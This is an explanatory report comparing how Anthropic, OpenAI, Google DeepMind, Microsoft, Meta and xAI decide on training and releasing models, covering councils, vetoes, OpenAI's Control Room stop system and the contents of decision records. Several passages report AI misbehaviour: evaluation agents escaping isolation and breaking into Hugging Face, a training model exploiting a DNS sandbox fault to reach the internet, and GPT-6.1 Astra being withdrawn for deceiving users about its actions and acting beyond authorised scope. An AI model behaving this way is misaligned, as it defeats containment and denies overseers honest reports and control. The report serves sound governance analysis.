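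Even a full review normally comes after the chief executive and the officer have decided. The reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the Trust receive it, and Anthropic asks for their public comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require this.

### The postponed training run

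Amodei later announced in a blog post that Anthropic would delay pre-training, the first stage of training, for its next model. According to Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?*, the delay is at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei said the company needed time to strengthen its security, and that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. He was also concerned about AI systems that help build their successors faster than people can oversee. Anthropic described the delay as a precaution and said no particular breach had prompted it.

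Mint attributes the delay to Anthropic and the explanation to Amodei, and mentions no decision by the officer, the board or the Trust. The reported reasons also match neither of the situations in which the policy obliges Anthropic to wait. The delay therefore looks like a voluntary pause, which the policy always allows. A procedure like this one does little to stop a chief executive who wants to slow down, so the delay is a weak test of it. It would be a better test if an officer refused to approve a training run that the chief executive wanted.

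The delay could still lead to a decision about thresholds. Mint also reports a METR estimate that Anthropic's AI abilities were advancing about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because AI tools were speeding up its research. Anthropic's threshold for automated research also refers to a doubling, but relative to the fastest sustained progress it has seen without significant help from AI, over at least three generations of models. METR's estimate therefore doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. If Anthropic decides it has, its commitments on delays could start to apply, and a heavily redacted Risk Report would need a full external review.

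Amodei said Anthropic could extend the delay in starting training beyond January if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security, but Mint does not report what standard the company would use. Under the policy, the officer would have to approve the start of training if that counts as a relevant development decision. The next Risk Report is due between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027. If Anthropic publishes it before training starts, the board, the Trust and at least 200 employees will be able to read the company's reasons in time to object.

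## Approval at OpenAI

OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, has a standing group that reviews capability changes, but the group can only recommend whether to proceed with a model. The chief executive or a designee decides. A committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, oversees these decisions.

### The joint board with Microsoft

OpenAI previously shared a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, a major investor. The board was supposed to review powerful new models before release. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from disputes over whether someone bypassed it.

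Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. A Microsoft spokesman at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. Microsoft later confirmed that the tests had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. It said the board had approved them afterwards.

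The other dispute concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, that the legal department thought the model did not need to go before the board. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who told her he had not said that. In 2024, OpenAI had announced that an outside law firm found that concerns about product safety did not lead to the directors' brief dismissal of Altman. That finding predates Hagey's account and doesn't settle whether GPT-4 Turbo needed approval.

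Both episodes partly concerned who decides whether a review is necessary. Microsoft already had the model it tested in India, so it could start without asking anyone at OpenAI. According to Hagey, the claim that GPT-4 Turbo needed no review came from the head of OpenAI, which was about to launch the model.

In December 2023 OpenAI adopted the first ("beta") version of its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks. The framework established a Preparedness team and the Safety Advisory Group, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies. The framework treated deployment as external release, so its promises about deployment seemed not to cover internal use.

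### Who recommends and who decides

An appendix to the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out who has which powers. "Leadership" in this document means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates.

| Matter | Safety Advisory Group | Leadership | Board of directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an unclear case falls under the framework | Decides | None set out | None set out |
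| Threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm | Reviews and approves | None set out | None set out |
| Whether to deploy a model, and with what safeguards | Recommends, with reasons | Decides | Its committee can review; the board can reverse |
| Whether to accept the risk that remains | Assesses the risk | Decides | Its committee can review; the board can reverse |
| Changes to the framework | Reviews and recommends | Decides | Its committee can review; the board can reverse |
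| Membership of the advisory group | None set out | Appoints the members and the chair | None set out |

The group's power over unclear cases addresses the problem that arose with GPT-4 Turbo. An executive who thinks a model needs no review can no longer decide this alone, as long as somebody notices that the case is unclear and asks the group.

Leadership has the stronger position on almost everything else. It chooses the members for one-year terms, which it can renew. It doesn't need to dismiss a member who frequently objects, since it can let the term run out without giving a reason. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so a recommendation can reflect one person's judgement even if most members disagree. OpenAI expects the role of chair to rotate, but leadership appoints each new chair.

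Leadership can also decide without the group. OpenAI says the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", meaning it cannot hold up a decision by refusing to give advice. There is a reasonable case for this, because otherwise the group could block a launch by failing to meet, even though nobody had given it a veto. But the clause is broader than this purpose requires, since it applies even when there is no emergency, for which the framework has a separate fast track, and when the group has not missed a deadline. A narrower rule could let leadership proceed without advice only if the group had received the evidence and had not answered within, say, a week.

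With the error rates used earlier for a council of five, an executive who ignored the group's advice would pass 20% of unsafe changes, the same as with no group. The group's value therefore depends on how much leadership listens to it. OpenAI documents the group's decisions and reasoning, and any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations, with some limits for highly sensitive information. An employee could then notice if leadership released a model against the group's advice, and could report a suspected breach of the framework. At Anthropic, at least 200 employees get the full report without asking.

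### What reaches the group

The framework covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing safeguards report already addresses the risks. It sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each of three categories of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

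OpenAI gives examples of what is covered. They include every frontier model it plans to release, and any agent that substantially advances the most capable systems, even if only staff use it. They also include a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if the old reports no longer reasonably apply. A review then goes through these steps:

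1. Staff run automated tests with preset warning scores and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it needs more evidence, it can recommend a "deep dive", such as expert testing or a laboratory study by outsiders.
3. For a model that has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains.
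4. The group recommends deployment, asks for more tests of the safeguards, or finds them insufficient and suggests better ones or different conditions.
5. Leadership decides.

The group must try to make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. This requirement is sensible, but it may make members reluctant to recommend the most disruptive option, not releasing the model at all.

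Suppose OpenAI ran the hypothetical coding agent, and its product team wanted to end the engineer's check on each release. The model would stay the same, so the request would reach the group only if it counted as a significant change in how the agent was used. It probably would reach the group if the agent had a Safeguards Report that relied on the check, because the framework lists forced human approval of an agent's actions as a possible safeguard against a misaligned model. An agent that had never come near a threshold would have no such report, and the team could probably end the check without telling the group. That would be reasonable for a framework about severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But a company that used the framework as its only approval procedure would miss most ordinary failures.

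OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision under these conditions, while Anthropic requires extra approvals for a decision that relies heavily on the argument that competitors are dangerous anyway. Outsiders can check a public acknowledgement more easily than an internal vote, though they may struggle to tell whose safeguards are more protective.

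### New documents in 2026

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework refers readers to the 2025 appendix for deployment decisions and does not create a new decision-maker. OpenAI (2026) described the older Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach.

The new document widens the range of harms that OpenAI assesses. It covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, which is far below the older framework's definition of severe harm. It also adds the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited as overseers of these risks for EU purposes. OpenAI must present material changes to the document to them and to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The document has no procedure for resolving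 a disagreement between the directors and the committee.

In July, AI agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI made many of its later changes in response to this incident. A second problem followed on 7 August, when OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

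The Preparedness Framework had no finished rules for a model that reached the Critical level. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model did. Until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, OpenAI was to "halt further development".

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a partial halt. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run of this kind remained on hold. Many Astra workloads were still paused, but some training and testing continued under the strictest security requirements. This may have been consistent with the framework if those requirements counted as the missing standard. The post doesn't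 specify who made that judgement or whether the advisory group recommended it.

OpenAI said in the same post that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training and deployment together. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* called this a rewrite. OpenAI appears not to have released a new version by the end of November 2026, so the 2025 appendix is probably still the best guide to who decides.

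### Safety cases and reviews between stages

The 2025 procedure was built mainly around deployment, but the July incident happened during testing. OpenAI has since proposed checks at earlier points.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge at each level, which makes safety harder to argue for than in aviation or nuclear power.

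A council that approves a training run only at the start is approving a model that does not exist yet. If it must also approve continuing the run, it can first look at how the half-trained model behaves. The drawback is that expensive computers may stand idle during the review.

OpenAI's initial guidelines include some conditions that could stop a training run. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, developers should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further progress. An urgent alert should reach a person on duty and pause the run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not apply when staff start to use the finished model.

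OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. In research, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a model can reach, and trains frontier models without live internet access. Once employees use a model for practical work, they can give it access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the post. At this stage, OpenAI depends more on the model's own alignment, and it monitors every internal deployment that uses tools.

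The move from research to internal use is a good point for a review, because the model gets much wider permissions before any customer has seen it. But OpenAI's wording is vague about who has authority. It writes that its determinations "may be reviewed with our Safety Advisory Group" and overseen by the board's committee. "May" could mean that the group sees only the difficult cases, which would be sensible if there are many reviews, or that staff choose when to consult it. "With" is weaker than "by", since it suggests a discussion that includes the people who made the determination.

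The 2025 framework is firmer than the November post because it makes the group responsible for reviewing the relevant reports on every deployment within its scope, even though leadership can go ahead without it. The November post doesn't withdraw that duty, so both can apply if the stage reviews are additional. If the post's looser wording replaces the duty, the group has lost part of its role. OpenAI could settle this by publishing which determinations must go to the group.

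### The September pause

On 20 September 2026 a research model in training exploited a fault in its sandbox's settings for DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to contact an outside chatbot.

The monitoring system raised an alert, and a human reviewer acknowledged it. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, OpenAI explained that an automatic stop it had expected never happened, and that people were then unsure whether to end the run. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

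OpenAI had announced a rule for such situations a month earlier. The system was to page the safety, security and research teams about any likely violation of a critical security boundary. The teams were expected to pause the activity unless they could conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If the rule covered this alert, the run continued for about five times as long as it should have. The rule did not make any one person responsible for stopping the run, so each of the three teams may have assumed that another was handling it. The failed automatic stop seems to have made this worse, because the teams could take the continuing run as a sign that somebody had decided to leave it alone.

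OpenAI then extended the halt beyond the one run, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models and some other use of them with tools. IT之家 reports that the halt lasted 11 days. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report, training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

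It is less clear who ordered the wider pause. OpenAI presented it as a company decision and did not attribute it to Altman, the advisory group or the board's committee. Who approved resuming matters more than who ordered the pause, because somebody had to judge that the new safeguards were good enough while the company was losing ground to competitors.

OpenAI has acknowledged that pressure. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote on 30 November that the pause had been for safety and security work. They cited the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for industry-wide standards. Under their proposal, developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would be based on whether developers can reliably monitor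 a model's behaviour. Common standards would make it easier for an internal group to recommend a delay, because leadership could expect competitors to be delayed too.

### Control Room

On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that carries out decisions to stop research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Each job must get an identification number from Control Room before it starts. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the number is still authorised. A monitoring system or a researcher can stop the job by having Control Room cancel the number, which makes every later request fail.

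The maximum delay is 35 seconds, because the software stores recent authorisations to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero. The job's program may keep running after a stop, but it gets nothing more from the model. Cutting off the model this way has an advantage over relying on each research program to shut itself down, since researchers write many such programs and change them often.

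If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests. According to The Insider, this already applied to research on frontier models and was due to cover the rest within days, and OpenAI also keeps checking for models run outside the system. Refusing everything is safer, but a fault in one service can then stop all the research that depends on it. Researchers with a deadline will have a strong reason to ask for an exemption, so somebody needs authority over exemptions too.

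Control Room would have shortened only part of the September delay. The 35 seconds begin when it receives the instruction to stop, and on 20 September most of the two and a half hours may have passed before anyone was sure that the run should stop. A faster stop may still help indirectly, if people hesitate less when stopping is easy and reliable, or if OpenAI lets the monitor give the instruction without waiting for a person.

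CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has not published independent test results, how often it has used the system, or how many stops followed false alarms. The false-alarm figure matters most to anyone who wants to copy the design. If nine stops in ten turn out to be unnecessary, staff will probably press for a higher threshold for triggering a stop.

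Control Room is also connected to approval, because every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. This resembles a release system that refuses unapproved changes. Raj does not say who approves the safety cases. If the team that wants to run a job can approve its own safety case, the link between the two will show only that someone completed the document.

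### The withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, during the training pause, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. The cancellation was a separate decision from the pause, which did not cover GPT-6.1 Astra.

The Wall Street Journal published the reasons on 28 September. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was more deceptive and did not always tell users honestly what it had done. It also had a problem with "scope authorization", which meant that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to reuse the same base model for further training.

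Neither fault depends on a capability threshold. A model can be more deceptive than its predecessor without being better at cyberattacks or biology, so a council that compared only capability scores could have approved it. After the GPT-4o update, however, OpenAI had added new grounds for blocking a launch, including deception. OpenAI had also measured both faults against the previous model, so the objectors had evidence beyond a vague sense that something was wrong.

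Jain explained the decision in public, but she may not have made it. Leadership may have accepted a recommendation from the advisory group, or acted before the group finished its review. Altman said on television that the cancellation was part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. If he is right, little can be learned from the case about what happens when safety staff object to a model that users would like. thezvi still gave OpenAI credit for cancelling the release and for being open about it.

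### Whether the board's committee can halt a release

The chief executive accepted or made both of these decisions, so neither shows what the Safety and Security Committee could do if he disagreed. Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee receives "visibility into processes", can review decisions, and can require reports from leadership. The power to reverse a decision belongs to the board as a whole.

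Two agreements from October 2025 give the committee more authority. OpenAI was then restructuring its business as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as a duty to its shareholders, and it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object. Delaware's statement of no objection records that the committee can require safeguards, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. California's memorandum of understanding with OpenAI has similar terms on safety.

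The agreements are newer than the framework, and OpenAI made them with officials who supervise charities, so on paper the committee can veto releases. However, there are several reasons to doubt that it could easily do so.

The committee can demand reports, but the framework sets no minimum period between telling the committee about a release and launching the model. If leadership tells it the evening before, the committee would have only a few hours to read before deciding whether to halt a launch that customers are already waiting for.

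The committee's independence is also limited. Under the agreements, its chair sits on the Foundation's board but may attend the company's board meetings only as an observer. When OpenAI completed the restructuring, nearly all the Foundation's other directors also sat on the company's board. The company's directors must put the Foundation's mission ahead of shareholders' interests on safety and security questions. That helps, but it requires people who weigh profit in other decisions to ignore it in these.

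There is also no public record of the committee using the power. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chaired it at the time of the agreements, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could request delays until OpenAI had put certain safeguards in place. He would not say whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee has good reason to keep the details of an unreleased model secret, but it could publish how many delays it has required without naming any model.

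The most serious limit may be that the strongest power Delaware's statement names applies when a model is being released, and staff may have been using the model for months by then. Neither of the earlier incidents involved a release: OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and the September model reached the internet during training. The agreements also let the committee oversee safety in development and require measures to reduce risk, so it could argue that pausing a training run is one such measure.

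## Approval at Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI each publish a framework for severe risks, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, and all four revised theirs between February and June 2026. The frameworks mostly cover dangerous capabilities and how to test for them. The passages on who approves a model are short, and xAI's framework does not identify who decides.

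### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), while products built on the models go through separate reviews. The report doesn't list the forum's members or give a voting rule. Google also has an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The council makes recommendations on the long-term opportunities and risks of artificial general intelligence but does not approve models.

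Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has two kinds of capability threshold. At a Critical Capability Level, a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. At a Tracked Capability Level, which version 3.1 introduced in April, the possible harm is significant but not severe. A model reaches a decision as follows:

1. Staff fully assess a new frontier model before its first external release. They reassess a later version only if it has gained abilities that could undermine the original reasons for accepting the risk.
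2. The tests include alert thresholds, set slightly below the critical levels, to catch a model that might reach one before the next assessment.
3. If a model sets off an alert, staff work out how close it is to the critical level and write a response plan.
4. Staff add safeguards and assess the risk that remains. A model at a critical level also needs a safety case.
5. The "appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind releases the model externally only if it is.

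The response plan in the third step can be to move the alert threshold, if staff judge that the model is still far from the critical level. This is sometimes right, because a threshold set too low produces false alarms. But the framework doesn't require anyone outside the assessment to agree that the alarm was false.

It is also unclear who the "appropriate governance function" is. It is probably the Launch Review forum for releases, though the framework never mentions it. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that a "corporate governance body" had to approve the safety case before general release. "Function" is vaguer because it could mean a single manager.

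The framework covers only some internal deployment. For misuse risks, Google DeepMind does not require approval for use by its own staff, and relies on background checks and access limits instead. For risks from misalignment or automated AI research, the governance function must also approve "high-risk" internal uses, such as building the company's security infrastructure. A team that decides for itself whether its use is high-risk may be tempted to say it isn't, to avoid delay.

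Google DeepMind may also argue that its own release adds little risk because another company's equally capable model has weak safeguards. Unlike Anthropic, it requires no extra approvals when it relies heavily on that argument. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomed the new thresholds but justifiably called the one-paragraph governance section "thin".

### Microsoft

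Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) gives the decision to the "Executive Officers" responsible for the company's AI governance programme or their delegates.

Staff first test a model's general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, during and after pre-training, after further training and before deployment. They repeat these tests at least every six months, so they may notice if new tools have made an old model more capable. If the results suggest a dangerous ability, staff assess it more deeply and rate the risk as low, medium, high or critical. They must record their assumptions, methods and results, and any doubts about the evaluation's validity. These doubts may be the most useful part for a decision-maker, because a test score rarely shows how easily the test could have missed something.

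Microsoft can deploy a model under its ordinary AI rules if the model's risk is rated low or medium. A high or critical rating requires further review and safeguards. The officers then receive the ratings from before and after the safeguards, with a recommendation arguing that the risk is now low or medium, that the benefits outweigh it, and that Microsoft can deploy the model securely. The officers must also judge whether staff tried in good faith to find out what the model could do. Few procedures require this judgment, and it is hard to make from the documents alone because the staff being judged wrote them.

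The framework doesn't restrict who can be a delegate, so an officer could delegate the decision to an executive who is waiting to use the model in a product. It also has no rule for disagreements between officers. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, but doesn't specify who would order the pause. Microsoft tracks five dangers but has written thresholds for only three. It is still researching how to set thresholds for the other two, loss of control and harmful manipulation, so the officers have no preset standard for them.

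The framework gives Microsoft's responsible AI office a limited formal role in these decisions. The Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes to the rules before Microsoft adopts them, but the framework doesn't make clear whether the officer is also one of the deciders or delegates. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a central oversight process that verifies before release that staff have dealt with a system's risks.

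Microsoft's framework has no separate rules for internal deployment. Its tests during training could catch a dangerous model before staff start using it, but it is unclear whether internal use counts as the "deployment" that the officers approve. The framework is subject to board oversight and to independent internal audit, which Schuett recommends for AI developers.

### Meta

On 8 April 2026, Meta replaced its earlier framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it called "significantly updated and more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new framework gives most of the authority to the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who reports to the Chief AI Officer.

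Meta's process has three stages. In "anticipate", staff compare the planned model with similar ones and consider how it could contribute to a catastrophe. In "evaluate and mitigate", they test a version without safeguards, and the two officials rate its risk as critical, high, or at most moderate. The rating determines the safeguards the model needs. In "decide", staff reassess the risk with those safeguards in place, and the relevant teams and other reviewers look at the results before the decision.

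The framework is inconsistent about who makes that decision. In one passage, either the Chief AI Officer or the Director may approve a model. In another, the Director runs the process and deployment requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. With the error rates used earlier for a council, a single decider passes 20% of unsafe models. That rises to 36% if either official can approve and staff ask the second whenever the first refuses, and falls to 4% if both must approve. The 36% and 4% figures assume that the officials judge independently, which is unlikely when one works for the other.

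If the Director can approve a model alone, the same person is responsible for both the assessment and the decision. The framework also doesn't prevent the Chief AI Officer from running the teams that build the models. Meta does have a rule to withhold some of its risk tests from the teams that train models, which helps with independence because those teams can't train a model to pass them.

Another rule stops a deployment without anyone having to object. Meta gives a model simple hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. If the model succeeds at 75% or more in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk and does not deploy it until harder tests are complete.

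If a model is likely to be more capable in dangerous areas than earlier ones, Meta also does a preliminary assessment before A/B testing it on a small share of users. A check makes sense here because the people in the test are already using the model. Minor changes, including minor fine-tuning and new tools, keep the original model's risk rating, but the framework doesn't specify who decides that a change is minor.

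Meta counts internal use as a kind of deployment, so the approval rule may apply to it. Meta promises to assess the risks of internal use regularly and, "as appropriate", to give authorities a summary. For each public release, it publishes a preparedness report with the test results, its reasons for deploying the model and an account of the internal process that led to the recommendation to deploy. If Meta redacts anything, it explains why as far as it safely can.

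Meta is still developing its procedure for complaints about breaches of the framework. Staff will be able to report anonymously, but every report will eventually reach the Chief AI Officer, the Director and an internal governance team. A complaint that the Director ignored a test result would therefore reach the Director, among others. Anthropic's rule for complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer avoids this problem.

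### xAI

xAI's framework took effect on 30 June 2026. Under it, the company goes ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. xAI (2026) writes that the "final decision" reflects an overall judgement of the evidence, but not whose judgement it is.

The framework mentions "risk owners", who are responsible for reducing particular risks and watching for serious incidents. It doesn't include their names or job titles, and it doesn't give them the power to stop a release. Its two-sentence governance section refers to internal structures and to legal and compliance reviews.

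xAI does a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. It may do smaller evaluations when it updates a model, after a serious incident, or when a new use or connection to its other systems materially increases the risk. It documents the results and requires evaluations before public release. The rule about acceptable risk also mentions "use", which could include internal use, but no approval step applies specifically to it.

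The previous version (xAI, 2025) was more specific in some ways. To be deployed, a model had to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. The second threshold was lenient, since a model that lied 49 times in 100 would pass, but outsiders could dispute the number. The 2026 framework refers to "risk tiers" without defining them. The 2025 version also promised that staff could report breaches anonymously and with protection from retaliation, while the newer one mentions only "employee escalation" and reporting channels.

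xAI lists system prompts among its safeguards, so an edit to one could weaken a safeguard. The framework has no approval step for such edits, even though xAI promised one after the Grok incidents of 2025. The company may have put that step in an internal procedure instead.

### The six developers compared

| Developer | Who assesses | Who decides | Who can veto or reverse | Internal deployment | What is written down |
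|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Specialists, with comments from other staff | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust must also approve some Risk Reports | Covered, sometimes after use begins | Risk Report, internal feedback and decision |
| OpenAI | Staff, then the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | Board can reverse; its committee can halt a release | Partly covered | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports, the group's reasoning |
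| Google DeepMind | Internal experts, sometimes with outsiders | Launch Review forum for releases; otherwise an unnamed "governance function" | Not stated | High-risk uses only, for some dangers | Assessment of remaining risk; safety case at critical levels |
| Microsoft | Internal experts, sometimes with outsiders | Executive Officers or their delegates | Not stated; board has general oversight | Not treated separately | Ratings before and after safeguards, and a recommendation |
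| Meta | Several disciplines, under the Director of Alignment and Risk | Chief AI Officer or, in one passage, the Director | Not stated; board has general oversight | Regular assessment; approval unclear | Public preparedness report with reasons |
| xAI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Possibly covered as "use" | Results of risk assessments |

Google DeepMind is the only one of the six companies where a group seems to make the final decision on releases. If one senior member usually settles the matter, though, that person is effectively the sole decision-maker. At OpenAI and Meta, fewer people can catch a mistake, but it is clearer who is accountable.

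The people who might object to a decision often learn of it too late. Anthropic's board and Trust normally hear about it afterwards, and OpenAI has set no minimum notice for its board's committee. The other four frameworks don't require the company to tell its directors about a particular model before release. Public reports come later still. Google published its reasons for considering Gemini 3 safe when it launched the model, and Meta's preparedness reports also come out around the time of release, so readers' objections are more likely to affect the next model than the one described.

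Only OpenAI has a committee outside management with a general written power to halt releases, and the committee's independence is limited. Anthropic's Trust can refuse approval in one narrow situation. None of the other four frameworks gives such a power to anyone outside management. Alphabet's directors sit on the AGI Futures Council, but the council only makes recommendations. The UK AI Security Institute had early access to Gemini 3, and Apollo Research and others assessed it, but Google doesn't say any of them could block the release.

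### What the comparison can't show

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* surveys twelve developers' policies, including those of all six companies here. At least four of the six have since replaced the versions it covers, so it is a limited check. METR describes such policies as a way to keep risks at "an acceptable level". The newer frameworks still fit that description, but they differ in how clearly they identify the person who decides what is acceptable.

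The more recent *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) ranks Anthropic first overall. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh with a failing grade. These changes match the impression that Meta's framework has become more specific and xAI's less so. But the index grades six areas of safety, so a company's rank could change for reasons unrelated to who approves its models.

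A company may have rules that its published framework leaves out. Google DeepMind's framework doesn't name a body that approves releases, but the Launch Review forum appears in a different document. Microsoft and xAI may also have detailed internal procedures that they don't publish. A company can also publish a good procedure and not follow it, much as Microsoft bypassed the safety board it shared with OpenAI.

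Outsiders have few ways to find out which is the case. Kumari notes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing still happens inside the companies. Nearly all of the decisions are made there too. Most decisions that become public are approvals, because people can see the models a company releases but seldom hear about those it holds back. A company that had refused half of its proposed releases could publish the same framework as one that had never refused any.

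## What a decision record contains

A decision record states what a company decided in a particular case, who made the decision, why, on what evidence and under what conditions. A published framework describes only how the company should decide. Staff need the record as much as outsiders do, because within a year some of the people who approved a change will have left and the rest may remember the decision differently.

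### Four documents that people confuse

A company can have plenty of paperwork about a change and still lack a decision record.

| Document | Question a reader can answer with it | Example for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of a meeting | What did people discuss, and when? | The council spent forty minutes on the product team's request |
| Decision record | What did the council permit, why, and within what limits? | The agent may release some kinds of code unconfirmed until a set date |
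| Audit log | What did people and systems do, and in what order? | The agent released a change at 2:20 a.m. |
| Public system card | What can the model do, and how did its developer test it? | The vendor's model did well on coding tests |

Minutes, which somebody usually takes anyway, may not be an adequate substitute for a decision record, because a meeting can end without anyone stating what it decided. *GADR* (2026), a paper on extracting decisions from transcripts of software meetings, describes inexperienced teams whose discussions become so tangled that the decisions remain implicit even to the participants. A full recording may not help either. According to Pink Sheet's *Minutes Matter*, the FDA refuses to record its formal meetings, although the minutes sometimes cause confusion, and a recording could make the official file less clear. A remark someone made while thinking aloud might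 later look like a reason for the decision.

Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, distinguish records from a system, such as logs of what it did, from records about it, such as risk assessments. An audit log, which is a record from the system, can show that the agent had permission to release code, but not whether the council had good reason to give it. A log is sometimes enough, because if nothing was unsettled, there was no decision to record, as Brandes (2026) points out in *Record Sufficiency*. For example, a spelling correction within a range that the council has already approved needs only a log entry.

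A system card is for outsiders. OpenAI publishes details of its risk assessments in system cards or other reports when it launches a model. The software company could read its vendor's card closely and learn nothing about what the agent might do to the company's online shop. Some documents, such as Anthropic's Risk Reports, both describe models and argue that their risks are acceptable.

### The fields and what each one prevents

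Brandes suggests testing whether an entry belongs in the record by leaving it out and checking what a reader can no longer do. The reader should be able to explain the decision, know how far to rely on it, work through it again, and challenge it. For a capability council, that test supports the following fields.

| Field | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the system | The vendor replaces the model, and everyone assumes that the old approval covers the new one |
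| Change requested and change approved | The product team asks for everything, gets part of it, and remembers getting everything |
| Proposer | Nobody knows who wanted the change or who can explain its purpose |
| Deciders and their authority | A chat message from a senior manager passes for an approval |
| Evidence seen | After a fault, nobody can tell whether the council ignored a warning or never received it |
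| Evidence missing | Later readers assume that somebody tested everything |
| Options considered | A new team spends a month preparing a proposal that the council has already rejected |
| Votes and dissent | A narrow decision looks unanimous, and a specific warning disappears |
| Interests declared | A reader can't tell that a member's bonus depended on the launch |
| Reasons | People can't tell whether the decision still makes sense |
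| Conditions | Staff treat a limited approval as an unlimited one |
| Expiry date | The permission outlives the project that needed it |
| Events that reopen the decision | Circumstances change, and noticing is nobody's job |

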